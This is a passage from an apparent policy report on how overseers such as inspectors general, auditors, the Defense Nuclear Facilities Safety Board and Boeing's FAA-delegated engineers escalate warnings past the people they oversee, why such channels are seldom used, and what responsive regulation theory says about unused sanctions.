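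The channel worked as the Act intends, since the report reached Congress complete and on time. The evidence doesn't show whether Walpin lost his job because of the letter, but other inspectors general had good reason to notice that he lost it afterwards.

### The inquiry of 2012

In August 2012 Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to 73 inspectors general to ask why Congress heard from them so late. He had in mind a recent case at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. The agency had spent about $800,000 on a lavish conference in Las Vegas in October 2010. Its inspector general, Brian Miller, investigated for nearly a year before the story became public in April 2012. Agency leaders knew of the inquiry, but Congress "remained in the dark", Issa complained, as quoted in Government Executive's *Lawmaker seeks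 more frequent alerts from inspectors general* (2012).

Issa asked each office whether it had sent a seven-day letter since January 2009, and whether it had kept any serious problem from Congress. According to Federal News Network, he also wrote that inspectors general should give information directly to Congress instead of using the threat of a letter as leverage over the agency. Such a threat may well get a problem fixed, but the agency fixes it in exchange for the inspector general's silence, so Congress never learns about it.

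Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, answered within three weeks. His office had sent no seven-day letters since January 2009 and knew of no serious or flagrant problem in the department that Congress had not heard about (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2012). Scovel attributed the lack of letters to his office's frequent contact with Congress. In that time, it had given testimony or statements for 31 committee hearings, briefed committee staff on new issues, called and emailed them, and sent out a monthly summary of its work.

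This is a fair answer for ordinary problems, where briefings probably inform Congress better than a rare formal letter does. It is less convincing in a crisis, because a briefing requires nothing of the agency head, whereas a seven-day letter makes the head personally send the accusation to Congress and decide what to say about it. Scovel was also judging his own office's openness, and a committee cannot easily check for warnings it never received.

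A spokeswoman for Miller's office told Government Executive that the office was working with Congress and other inspectors general on timely notification. The inspectors general's joint council declined to comment.

The two academics the magazine consulted disagreed about Issa's proposal. Donald Kettl, then dean of public policy at the University of Maryland, said investigators need time to look into suspicions quietly before they become public. He said early disclosure would be unfair to managers if an allegation proved unfounded, and would encourage people to make allegations to embarrass an agency. Paul Light of New York University supported Issa and wanted Congress to clarify when a letter is merited. He accepted that a letter cannot reveal an investigation that might lead to criminal charges, but said it can cover a major breach in an agency's operations.

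Both points can be right, because Kettl's applies to an untested allegation and Light's applies once the inspector general is confident of the facts. By then, the agency's embarrassment is a poor reason for Congress to wait. The Act does not distinguish between these stages, and its trigger still has the wording that Light wanted Congress to clarify.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 2019

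On 29 October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Charles Sheehan, sent a seven-day letter to Andrew Wheeler, who ran the agency. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *"Seven Day Letter" to Administrator Wheeler* (2019) concerned two refusals to cooperate fully and provide information, one during an audit and one during an administrative investigation. Both involved Wheeler's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson. One dispute was about how Jackson had obtained a science adviser's testimony before she delivered it to Congress.

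The letter was thus addressed to the boss of the man it was about, and the process under the Act relied on that boss forwarding it. The rule worked reasonably well. The EPA Office of Inspector General published the letter and its attachments on 6 November, the day after Wheeler's one-week deadline.

The agency's general counsel wrote a memorandum disputing the inspector general's legal position, and Sheehan wrote a reply, which his office also published. The dispute mattered beyond this case because inspectors general depend on officials answering their questions. If a chief of staff can choose which questions to answer, every official below him can do the same.

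Jackson kept his job until February 2020, when he left for a mining industry association. The letter had put his refusals on the public record within eight days and made the agency defend them, but it could not make him answer the questions. A seven-day letter only transfers a dispute to Congress, which must then use its own powers, such as subpoenas and control of the agency's budget, if it wants a different result.

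The same office had used the channel in 2013, when the Chemical Safety Board, a small agency it also oversees, withheld documents. Both letters, unlike Walpin's, were about access to information. A refusal to hand over evidence is perhaps the easiest flagrant problem to prove, because the inspector general witnesses it directly.

### The intelligence complaint of 2019

Employees of US intelligence agencies can use a related route to tell Congress of an "urgent concern", meaning a serious abuse or violation of law in intelligence work. The employee takes the complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies. The Director then has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the congressional intelligence committees.

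On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, including a phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, so the seven days ended on 2 September.

Maguire did not forward the complaint. He asked the Justice Department for advice, and its lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the law covers only intelligence activities within the Director's authority, which do not include a president's diplomatic call. On that view, the seven-day deadline did not apply.

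The Justice Department's lawyers had a textual argument, since Congress wrote a limited definition. But their reading let the official who receives a warning reconsider a question that the Act gives to the inspector general, and they worked for an administration whose head was the subject of the complaint. The deadline offers little protection if that official can decide that the warning falls outside the channel. Dozens of inspectors general later asked the department to withdraw or change its opinion.

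Congress found out because Atkinson went around Maguire. On 9 September he wrote to the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, telling them that an urgent complaint existed and that the Director had not passed it on. He did not describe its contents. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later and made the dispute public. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Two months later, Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson.

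In his letter, Atkinson respected the complaint's classification and the Director's control over the document, but he treated the complaint's existence as something Congress was entitled to know. Without the letter, the committees would not have known what to ask for, at least until somebody leaked it.

### A longer delay, 2025–26

A later complaint shows how much can depend on such an alert. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint involving Trump's second-term Director, Tulsi Gabbard. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. In June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the claims would amount to an urgent concern if true, but she could not say whether they were credible. Three days later she decided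 that the first claim was not credible and that she still could not assess the second.

An employee in that position may go to the intelligence committees directly, but must first get guidance from the Director's office on how to transmit classified material securely. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that the inspector general's office asked for this guidance at least monthly from June. It arrived on 30 January 2026. Senior members of Congress saw the complaint in early February, as the Wall Street Journal revealed its existence.

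The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, blamed the delay on factors including the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes in Gabbard's office, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). In December, Gabbard told Fox that nobody had informed her the guidance was pending, and promised to provide it. Her general counsel then said the White House would first consider whether to claim executive privilege, the President's right to keep some communications from Congress. That review took most of another two months.

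Some of these reasons are plausible. Fox described the underlying intelligence as exceptionally sensitive and said he would probably not have classed the complaint as urgent. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said both inspectors general had found it not credible, although Johnson rejected only one of the two allegations in the second memorandum. But even a weak complaint can show whether a channel works, and this one was stuck for more than seven months in an office headed by the person it concerned. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, told CBS News that someone could simply have phoned Congress to say a complaint was coming.

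### Writing straight to Congress

In March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, bypassed the agency head. His office wrote to congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" its work over several months. The office cited a reporting duty in spending legislation, conceded that this duty had technically lapsed, and claimed an "inherent obligation" to tell Congress anyway.

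Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, date the letter to 2 March. The next day Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, confronted the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, with it at a hearing. According to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026), he said the letter described 10 instances in which department leaders had misled investigators or barred inquiries, and he threatened to hold up Senate business until officials answered him. Noem denied blocking anyone and said the inspector general could see whatever he needed if he gave details of the request. She had left office by 25 March, when Welch and Blumenthal asked Cuffari whether the obstruction had affected inquiries into a $220 million advertising campaign.

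A direct letter has no seven-day wait and gives the agency no chance to attach its own comments. No rule defines when to send one, and nobody has a duty to answer it. Cuffari got a quick response mainly because a hearing happened to be scheduled for the next day and a senator from the President's own party was willing to press the issue.

An agency head can still interfere before a warning is written. The Homeland Security Secretary, like the heads of Defense, Justice and Treasury, can legally stop an inspector general's inquiry, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. In a letter to Noem a month before the hearing, Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that no Homeland Security Secretary had ever used this power. But she alleged that the department kept reminding Cuffari of it and had demanded a list of all his active work, including criminal investigations.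 If that is accurate, the department was putting pressure on the inquiries that would produce a warning, which is more effective than intercepting the warning itself.

### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a channel that avoids most of these problems. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, where the department largely regulates itself. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order a site to close.

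The board normally addresses a recommendation to the Energy Secretary, who must accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and publish the answer. Under 42 U.S.C. 2286d, a different procedure applies if the board finds that a recommendation relates to an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety:

1. The board sends the recommendation to the Energy Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Defense Secretary.
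2. The Energy Secretary advises the President on it.
3. The President decides whether to accept or reject it.
4. The board promptly publishes the recommendation and sends it to congressional committees, once the President has received it.
5. The President promptly tells those committees what the decision is and why.

The Energy Secretary cannot withhold the warning, because the President already has it, and cannot reject it either. The President can reject it, but must give Congress reasons, and the public can read about the dispute. The main gap is the lack of firm deadlines, since "promptly" allows the White House to respond slowly. A majority of the board must also agree that the threat is imminent or severe, which could take longer than a decision by a single inspector general.

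The board appears never to have used this power. Any use would be hard to miss, because the law requires the board to publish the recommendation and notify Congress. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other material left over when weapons production halted could create imminent hazards within two to three years, but it still sent the recommendation to the Energy Secretary through the ordinary route. This was defensible, because a danger two years away leaves time for the usual exchange of letters, but it suggests that the board sets a very high threshold for using the power.

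### Who can block the message

The routes differ most in who delivers the warning to the next level up.

| Route | First recipient | Who must pass it on | Can the first recipient block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day letter | Agency head | Agency head, to Congress | Only by breaking the law, and the inspector general can still tell Congress |
| Urgent concern judged credible | Director of National Intelligence | The Director, to the intelligence committees | In practice yes, for 23 days in 2019 |
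| Urgent concern not judged credible | The committees, after guidance from the Director's office | The employee | Not the committees, but the Director's office can withhold the guidance, as in 2025 |
| Inspector general's own letter to Congress | Congress | Nobody | No |
| Nuclear board's imminent-threat recommendation | Energy Secretary and President together | The board, to Congress and the public | No, but the President can reject it |
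| Urgent Notification | Justice Secretary | The inspectorate, by publishing it | No |

The addressee of a warning can block it most easily when the overseer needs something from them before showing it to anyone else. In the intelligence cases, secrecy creates that need. An inspector general at the EPA can publish a letter, and the prison inspectorate always does, but an intelligence employee who sends a classified complaint to Congress without guidance from the addressee may commit a crime. The addressee therefore controls how the complaint reaches Congress, even where the law gives them no right to refuse.

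Simultaneous delivery, as in the nuclear board's procedure, removes the problem with little downside. The agency head still learns of the warning at once and can comment, but Congress or the President no longer has to wait for those comments. When the material is secret, the overseer could tell the next level up only that a warning exists, as Atkinson did, while the lawyers argue about the contents.

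Neither change would protect the person who sends the warning. Walpin used the statutory route correctly, and Atkinson improvised when it failed. In each case, the President whose ally or conduct was at issue removed the inspector general within months.

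## What happens when the person raising the alarm works inside the company or is paid by it?

Inspectors general can lose their posts after sending a warning, but they draw a public salary. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and Boeing employs many of the engineers who check its aircraft for the US government. Governments rely on such people because they see far more than a visiting inspector, and embedded evaluators at AI companies would have the same advantage. But people in these positions also have more to lose by reporting the company, whether a client, a pay rise or a career.

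### Section 10A, step by step

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. In 1995 Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which obliges these firms to escalate illegal acts that the company will not put right. The warning ends up with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, but GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) shows how many steps come first:

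1. An auditor who learns that an illegal act has or may have occurred tells the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the board of directors or its audit committee knows.
2. If the company does not deal with a serious problem, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of its notice.
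4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

The second step has three conditions, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the statute. The illegal act must have a material effect on the accounts. Senior managers must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and the board must have failed to make them do so. The auditor must expect this failure to justify departing from its standard report or resigning.

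The auditor should receive a copy of the board's notice to the SEC, so the auditor can tell if the board has stayed silent and must then act. The SEC should therefore know within about two business days of the auditor's report to the board. The seven-day letter has no such automatic step.

Most of the delay can happen earlier, because the statute sets no fixed deadline for managers to fix the problem and the auditor decides when they have had long enough. The third condition also means that the duty applies only when relations with the client are close to breaking down. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to accept another promise to fix the problem. An auditor cannot escape the duty by resigning.

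### Twenty-nine reports

The SEC received 29 of these reports between 1996, when the duty took effect, and 15 May 2003. Six of them had arrived by December 1999. The SEC keeps the reports private because they are meant to help its investigators.

Few of them were trivial. In 2003 the SEC was actively investigating ten of the companies named and had brought actions against eight. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had shut down or was very small, and others because the company had taken corrective steps that satisfied the SEC.

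GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) describes a disagreement about why there were so few reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, argued that a low number was to be expected because managers and boards usually act when an auditor brings them a problem. SEC officials accepted that as one reason but also suggested that some auditors decided a report was not required, which the institute disputed.

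John Dingell, the Democratic congressman who had asked for both reviews, called the numbers "abysmal". In a letter that the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003) published, he noted that the SEC had brought 150 accounting cases in 14 months and asked where the missing reports were.

Dingell's comparison overstates the gap, because an accounting case can arise from a fraud that the auditor never noticed or that the company corrected when told. The SEC's own search is a better test. By the end of 1999, it had found seven further cases in which an auditor might have been required to send it a report. It concluded that four did not require one, and the other three were under active enforcement. Three possible omissions against six reports is a poor record, though the numbers are very small and the SEC could count only the cases it had found.

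Auditors sent fewer than two reports a year up to the end of 1999 and almost seven a year after that. In October 2000 the SEC filed its first actions against auditors for failing to report, and by May 2003 it had filed seven. Five of the auditors accepted suspensions from SEC work of between one and ten years. Fear of suspension may well have encouraged others to report, but so may the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, which destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

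Congress then tried to make auditors less dependent on managers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the company still pays the auditor's fee, but the auditor answers to the audit committee instead of management, the lead partner changes every five years, and the firm may not sell the client certain other services. GAO expected these rules to help auditors comply with the standards on fraud, but its count ends too soon after the Act to show whether they did.

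### The British duty after BCCI

When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991 after an enormous fraud, bank auditors in Britain had a legal right to report concerns to the Bank of England but no duty to do so. Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who investigated the collapse, recommended a duty. The government accepted this in October 1992, according to a written answer in Hansard, and Parliament debated the rules in February 1994. Ministers extended the rules to auditors of building societies, insurers and investment firms.

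Like any mandatory trigger, the duty to report let an auditor who was afraid of offending a client blame the law. Anthony Nelson, the Treasury minister, told MPs that the duty would give auditors more leverage when they insisted that companies be open with them and correct problems (Hansard, 1994).

The current version is in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001). An auditor must go to the regulator on a reasonable belief that any of the following applies:

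- the firm may have broken a rule, in a way that could matter to the regulator's decisions
- there is information that could affect whether the firm still meets the conditions of its authorisation
- the firm may not be able to stay in business.

The duty also applies when the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean report or must disclose certain failings in them. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, warns audit firms in *Auditors' obligations to report to the FCA* that the duty continues after their appointment ends.

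| | Section 10A, United States | British duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An illegal act with a material effect that the company has failed to remedy | A reasonable belief that something may be seriously wrong |
| First to hear | Management, then the board | The regulator, if the auditor chooses |
| Who informs the regulator | The board, or the auditor if the board does not | The auditor |
| Duty to look for wrongdoing | Audits must include procedures to detect certain illegal acts | The 1994 rules added none |

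The last row shows that American law is stricter about detection. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* calls for procedures that give "reasonable assurance" of detecting illegal acts, while British ministers deliberately left out a duty to seek out fraud. Austin Mitchell, a Labour MP, objected that a duty to report fraud was no good without a duty to detect it, and added that council auditors already had to search for unlawful acts. Nelson replied that he did not want to turn auditors into "snoopers or narks", which would damage their relations with clients and raise costs.

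In the House of Lords, Lord Eatwell raised the underlying problem that auditors depend for future work on the directors they audit. Shareholders formally appoint an auditor, he said, but in practice the directors choose one, and auditors commonly call the directors "the client" and hope to sell them tax advice and consultancy. He wanted an independent body to appoint auditors, as the Audit Commission did for local councils. Lord Henley, for the government, answered that councils spend public money and that choosing a company's auditor is a matter for its shareholders (Hansard, 1994). This was a weak answer for banks, since the public had just seen how many people a bank's failure can hurt.

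### A duty that few auditors used

The direct route produced few warnings. By 2010 auditors had a duty to report to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised the banks. FSA (2010), a discussion paper written with the accounting regulator, referred to the "currently low level" of reporting under the duty and to a concern that auditors were not complying with it.

The FSA, which received these reports, was partly at fault. It was still considering whether to name a contact and set a procedure for them 16 years after Parliament approved the duty to report. Its penalties were also poorly suited to enforcing that duty. It could disqualify an auditor from acting for regulated firms or refer the auditor to a disciplinary body, but it could not impose a fine itself. Disqualifying a large accounting firm over one missed report would have been drastic, so the threat was probably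 not very credible.

The banking crisis of 2008–09 was the hardest test of the duty. *Auditors* (2011), a report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, put most of the blame on the banks but called the complacency of their auditors "a significant contributory factor". The committee concluded that the auditors had either missed the danger or seen it and failed to alert the supervisors, but it did not decide which. The difference matters because a duty to report cannot help when the auditor has missed the danger, as Mitchell argued in 1994.

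The committee also explained that a private channel is especially useful in banking because an honest auditor who fears starting a run may not publicly qualify a bank's accounts, but can still talk to the supervisor in confidence. Yet auditors and regulators had met so rarely as the crisis approached that the committee accused both of "dereliction of duty". It wanted a law requiring quarterly meetings for each bank whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regular meetings would also make a warning less dramatic, since the auditor could mention a worry without first deciding that it justified a formal report.

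The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over part of the FSA's work, eventually penalised an auditor for failing to report. In August 2024 it fined the accounting firm PwC £15 million (FCA, 2024). PwC had audited the 2016 accounts of London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public. A senior person at the company behaved aggressively towards the auditors, and the company gave them misleading information. PwC came to suspect fraud but did not tell the regulator. It later satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but the FCA did not accept this as an excuse because the suspicion itself had triggered the duty to report. Under section 10A, an auditor whose doubts had gone away would probably have had nothing to report.

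The company collapsed in January 2019, after thousands of investors had bought its bonds on misleading information. A warning from PwC might not have protected them. Dame Elizabeth Gloster's independent investigation found in 2020 that the FCA had mishandled other warnings about the company.

This was the FCA's first fine against an audit firm, and it came 30 years after Parliament approved the duty. Linklaters' *FCA fines auditor for failing to flag fraud suspicions* notes that the FCA had publicly censured an auditor for the first time only a day earlier, under different rules. Auditors who ignored the duty therefore faced little practical risk for most of that time.

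### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

In aircraft certification, the company's own employees do some of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its employees makes many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had fewer than 50 staff.

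A member of the Boeing unit decides whether a part or design complies with the safety rules, as an FAA engineer would, but is paid by Boeing and has colleagues there waiting for a signature. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. After 2009, Boeing chose the members, and much of their contact with the FAA went through the unit's managers. A concern could therefore fail to reach the FAA even if nobody at Boeing decided to hide it.

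Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, while completing certification of the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the final report on the 737 MAX by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how often pressure changed a decision. The second figure is still troubling because people who are afraid to report pressure are unlikely to report the safety problem behind it.

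### Concerns that stayed at Boeing

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House committee found that unit members had several times known of a possible safety or certification problem and not alerted the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing staff worried that if they presented the MCAS software as a new function, the FAA might require more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agreed. In an earlier simulator test, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Unit members knew about the test, but Boeing did not share the finding with the FAA.

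In neither example did a manager stop an engineer from calling the regulator. The unit member in 2013 helped settle a question of wording and may not have seen it as a safety issue. Protection from retaliation would not have helped in that case, but a specific duty to tell the FAA about any new function that can move the flight controls might have.

The committee also found cases in which a concern reached the FAA but did not prevail. FAA specialists objected that debris from a bursting engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. Reporting directly to the regulator helps less when the regulator's managers tend to agree with the company.

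In a February 2021 report on the certification of the 737 MAX 8, the Transportation Department's inspector general similarly concluded that the arrangements at Boeing did not ensure that unit members were independent enough.

### The reform of 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the position of the unit members in four ways:

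- **Selection:** since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member whom the company selects.
- **Direct contact:** neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a member to speak to FAA staff or ask for their advice.
- **An FAA adviser:** the FAA assigns its own staff to keep in touch with members.
- **Non-interference:** a supervisor at a maker of large airliners who interferes with a member's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

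The direct-contact rule gives members the right to go to the FAA, much as British bank auditors had the right to go to the Bank of England before the BCCI scandal. A member still has to decide to call, and colleagues will know the call was voluntary.

The non-interference rule covers blatant conduct such as threats and harassment, as well as giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. It would be hard to apply to a manager who gives a difficult engineer a smaller pay rise. Members must report interference first to an office at the company, which investigates and informs the FAA. Congress had also routed complaints through the company in section 10A, but that section requires the auditor to go to the SEC if the board does not.

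### What changed at Boeing

Early evidence was discouraging. In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that 35% of a small sample of unit members had reported problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the regulator. That was only eight months after the Act, and before the FAA began approving new members. The question and sample differed from those used in 2016, so the two percentages do not show a trend.

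The best evidence comes from the expert panel that the Act set up, which reported in February 2024 after reviewing Boeing's documents and interviewing more than 250 people. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the management of its unit members had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still punish a member through pay or the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. The panel also found that employees doubted whether Boeing's internal reporting system would keep them anonymous.

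If the FAA is right, pressure continued in at least one case. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply. The episode reflects badly on Boeing's culture, but it also shows that the FAA learned of the pressure and acted on it.

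The FAA's own capacity remains in doubt. In an October 2024 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective. The audit also covered allegations of undue pressure.

### Protections in practice and on paper

Changing who manages the overseer is the reform with the best evidence. At Boeing, the expert panel found an improvement and attributed it to such a reorganisation. The improvement did not extend to pay and job security, which the reorganisation left under Boeing's control.

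Penalties for staying silent may encourage auditors to report. American auditors reported more often in the years when the SEC began to suspend those who had not, although Enron may explain part of the rise. British auditors reported little when the regulator's main sanction was one it would hardly ever use, and it is too early to know whether the PwC fine has changed that. Penalties also depend on the regulator being able to find out later that an auditor stayed silent. The SEC reads the notices companies must file when they change auditor, about 2,800 in fiscal year 2002, partly to look for reports it should have received.

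The legal right to contact the regulator looks weakest on its own. BCCI's auditors had this right. Boeing's unit members have had it since 2020, but nobody appears to have published figures on how often they use it. The right is still worth having, because without it a company could discipline an employee for calling the regulator. But it does little for someone who expects the call to count against them at their next salary review.

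None of these reforms completely stopped companies from choosing and paying their overseers. In 1994, Eatwell proposed that an independent body appoint financial firms' auditors, which would have ended the firms' choice of auditor but not their payment. An independent body already appointed local councils' auditors, but ministers decided not to try this for banks.

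## What does it mean when a bypass channel is hardly ever used?

Overseers seldom use their bypass channels. Surveys of US inspectors general found 11 seven-day letters in all the years they covered, auditors sent the SEC a few reports a year, and the nuclear safety board appears never to have invoked its power to go straight to the President. People close to such channels usually say that operators fix serious problems before anyone has to send a warning. That is sometimes true, but there would be just as few warnings if overseers were too frightened to send them.

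### Six explanations

Each explanation of rare use predicts something that an outsider could, at least in principle, go and check.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Emergencies are rare | Other measures of danger pick out few sites, and nearly all of those sites lead to a warning |
| The threat of a warning works | Operators fix serious problems once they learn that a warning is possible |
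| Informal calls do the work | The calls leave a trail, and repairs follow them |
| The trigger is too high or too vague | Overseers treat similar cases differently, and clearer wording changes the number of warnings |
| Overseers fear losing access, or a quarrel with the addressee | Warnings are rarest where the overseer depends most on the operator or the addressee |
| Past warnings changed nothing | Overseers stop using the channel after the first few attempts |

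Several of these explanations can hold at once. An overseer may telephone the operator about most problems because the formal trigger is vague, and may also avoid the trigger because the last letter caused a quarrel. Fear, the final explanation, looks weak for prisons, where Chief Inspectors were still using the Urgent Notification eight years after the first one. It is more plausible for inspectors general, who saw Gerald Walpin lose his job about five weeks after he sent a seven-day letter.

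### The arithmetic of rare use

The number of warnings to expect is a product of three quantities:

expected uses = inspections × share of sites that meet the trigger × chance that the overseer acts

An outsider can usually count the inspections and the uses, but the other two quantities are unknown, and a single equation cannot determine both. Very different situations could therefore produce the same number of uses. In the year to March 2026, for example, inspectors reported on 40 adult prisons and the Chief Inspector issued three notifications to adult prisons, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). (The two counts cover slightly different inspections.)

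| Share of prisons that meet the trigger | Chance that the Chief Inspector acts | Expected notifications from 40 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 100% | 3 |
| 15% | 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 30% | 3 |
| 75% | 10% | 3 |

Three prisons got a letter. Those were all the prisons in crisis if 7.5% met the trigger, but only three of the ten in crisis if 25% did.

Three letters are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each of the 40 inspections had the same independent chance of ending in a letter, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1.6% to 20%.

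A complete absence of warnings is no easier to interpret. If an overseer has 100 opportunities to use a channel, each at a different site, and uses it with probability p each time, the probability of never using it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a record of no uses would be surprising if p were much higher. But p is the share of sites in crisis multiplied by the chance that the overseer acts on a crisis. If the overseer always acts, the record suggests that fewer than about 3% of sites were in crisis. If the overseer acts one time in ten, the share could be as high as 30%. If the overseer never acts, all 100 sites could have been in crisis.

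Deterrence makes matters worse because it links the two unknowns. Suppose 10 of 40 prisons would be in crisis each year under a lax inspector, but only 3 under a strict one, whose reputation frightens governors into preventing the rest. The strict inspector sends a letter about every crisis, and the lax inspector about 30% of them. Both therefore send three letters a year, even though the strict inspector has prevented most of the crises and the lax one has ignored most of them.

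### Why a good sanction might gather dust

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators may hardly ever need a powerful sanction precisely because it is powerful. They start from the work of John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the firm wants to keep its costs down and the regulator wants the firm to comply. In many such games the regulator does best with a tit-for-tat strategy of cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it promptly, and forgiving it as soon as it complies again.

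Ayres and Braithwaite replace the single punishment with a series of increasingly severe ones, which they call an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily closes the plant, and finally revokes the firm's licence. Without this escalation, a firm can gain by stalling, since a long negotiation postpones the cost of complying and may reduce it. Escalation raises the penalty for stalling at every step. A firm that expects this settles early, so most of the regulator's work stays at the level of persuasion. The theory therefore predicts that the regulators with the heaviest sanctions will use them least.

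The idea drew on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a cluster of agencies that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies benign big guns. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, for instance, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a television station, but commentators described the Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

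The study's data could not show whether these agencies met their goals any better than the rest. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, offered the pattern as a basis for "theoretical speculation" and asked for fieldwork to test it. Because these agencies helped to suggest the theory, they cannot also count as proof of it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, class the pyramid as prescriptive writing, or advice on what enforcers ought to do.

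The theory also gives reasons to doubt that some unused powers are effective. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic has little leverage, because the operator can tell that using it would be politically impossible. The operator must also believe the threat. Keith Hawkins found that water pollution inspectors in Britain worked hard to make enforcement look inevitable, although the courts imposed trivial fines. Ayres and Braithwaite think such an agency is vulnerable to any company determined to call its bluff. They suggest that one famous case can do a great deal for a regulator's reputation, and they warn about sanctions that are like guns with an "untested or rusty" firing mechanism.

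The Urgent Notification meets these standards reasonably well. It sits above three lesser steps (daily talks with the governor, a call to a lead in the prison service and the ordinary report), and Chief Inspectors use it often enough for every governor to know of a case. The nuclear safety board also has a lesser step, its ordinary recommendations, but nobody at the Energy Department has ever seen it use its bypass channel.

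A letter to a minister carries no fine, so any deterrent effect has to come mostly from embarrassment, which can be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite cite interviews with executives whose companies had been through scandals. The executives cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though serious financial damage was not widespread.

Deterrence is harder to achieve in prisons. The notification letter follows the inspection within days, so a governor has no time to fix much in between. Fear of a notification would have to improve the prison before the inspection, and at Pentonville and Swaleside it evidently did not. A notification also brings extra managers and money, which a struggling governor might partly welcome.

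*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later challenged *Responsive Regulation* on a more basic point. It rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of how to regulate social action, citing research that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. This is a serious problem for a theory that recommends violence as a last resort, but it matters much less when the last resort is a letter.

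### When silence suits both sides

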